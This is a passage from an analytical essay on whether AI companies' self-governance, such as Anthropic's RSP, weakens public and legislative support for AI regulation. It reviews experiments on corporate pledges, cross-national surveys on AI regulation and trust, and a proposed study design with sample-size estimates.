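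The second experiment concerned insecticides that harm bees, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect. Kim and colleagues designed it to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They used Walmart's marketing about its efforts, added praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and gave all participants arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, the opposite of what the thesis would suggest.

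They also repeated the earlier test with the entire industry taking part and found no effect among participants overall. Among those who correctly understood what they had read, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, a borderline statistically significant result.

The most useful part of their study explains why the effect is so small. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to fight new regulations, which was associated with more support for those regulations. They also thought someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. The two reactions roughly cancelled each other out.

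Kim and colleagues studied only the general public, however, so their results don't contradict what Malhotra and colleagues found among activists and officials. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that companies with good reputations might have more influence when they lobby regulators directly, or might persuade activists to spend their time on companies instead of laws. For a technical subject like frontier AI, private lobbying could matter more than public opinion.

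A company's promises might also postpone a law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a mathematical model of companies, activists and regulators in which the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay would do relatively little harm for packaging, but it could be serious for AI if models improve as quickly as Amodei expects.

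### How far the results apply to AI

Anthropic differs from Coca-Cola and Walmart in ways that should make people more willing to support regulation. It publicly asks for binding rules, so nobody has to guess from its safety work whether it would oppose them. It also keeps saying that the problem is not solved. A reader who learns about the RSP from one of Amodei's essays also learns that he doesn't think self-regulation can solve the problem. People should therefore be less inclined to believe that someone is already fixing the problem than they were with bees.

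The attacks may work against this. Kim and colleagues thought that support for a regulation also depends on whether people think it is feasible. A voter who reads that the White House and wealthy investors are fighting every AI bill might decide that no strict law can pass, and lose interest in demanding one. The attacks would then reduce demand for law even if Anthropic's own behaviour had no effect.

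AI safety is also much harder for outsiders to assess than recycled plastic. People in the experiments gave little attention to the difference between 30% and 70%, even though anyone can understand it. Very few voters could say whether one laboratory's security standards are better than another's. A weak promise about AI could therefore reassure people almost as much as a strong one, and perhaps more easily than a weak promise about packaging.

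If half of all packaging companies use recycled plastic, the environment gets roughly half of the benefit, but Amodei argues that one careless AI developer could undo the care taken by all the others. People who understood this difference would be less reassured by Anthropic's conduct than by a similar promise about plastic, but it's not obvious that many people understand it.

The experiments also lasted only minutes and asked about subjects most people rarely consider. AI was much more prominent in American politics by November 2026. Voters who have decided that AI will do more harm than good are unlikely to change their minds after reading about a company's safety policy. They might be easier to influence on the details that make a law strong or weak, such as whether it requires audits or only disclosure, because few people have firm opinions about these.

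### Surveys about AI regulation and trust

More direct evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey and experiment in seven countries. In the experiment, researchers showed people proposed AI rules with different combinations of features to estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people preferred rules that put safety before innovation, and they preferred to have governments in charge rather than private bodies. These preferences held for different uses of AI, but results varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

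People who thought AI was very risky, or who knew more about it, were more likely to support regulation. Trust in technology companies had no significant connection with support. That counts against step 3, because if trusting these companies made people want fewer laws, those who trusted them most should have supported regulation less. But the result concerns technology companies in general, and someone could distrust Meta while being reassured by Anthropic.

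*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found a link between trust in AI companies and views on strong regulation, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was. The paper suggests that trust in a company may matter mainly because it affects how dangerous the technology seems. Trusting most companies probably makes their products seem safer. But a person who trusts Anthropic has a reason to believe its warnings, and may end up more worried about AI and more supportive of regulation.

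*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people who trusted the government were more supportive of both soft and strong AI regulation, but the seven-country survey found no such connection. The difference may come from the countries surveyed or the wording of the questions.

American opinion had turned against AI by 2026. GZERO Media wrote in April that only a minority of voters viewed the technology positively, and November's exit polls were negative too. If the self-governance thesis were true and its effect were large, we might have expected more public confidence after three years of published safety policies. But public opinion has many causes, including fears about jobs and electricity prices, and efforts by campaigners to influence it. By April, the non-profit Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to produce content about AI safety, according to The Philadelphia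 Inquirer. People might have been even more worried without the companies' policies.

A direct test could randomly assign people to four groups. One would read nothing about the companies, one would read about Anthropic's RSP, one about the White House accord, and one about both the accord and Sacks's attacks on Anthropic. Everyone would then say how much they supported a law that let the government block dangerous models. Each group would need roughly 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found for Walmart, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

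A sample that large is affordable in a survey of voters but much harder to get from lawmakers, whose reactions matter more. The United States has fewer than 7,400 state legislators, so over 40% of them would have to answer. A smaller study could compare only respondents who are told about the accord with respondents who are told nothing, and it would still detect a large effect like the one in Malhotra's simulations.
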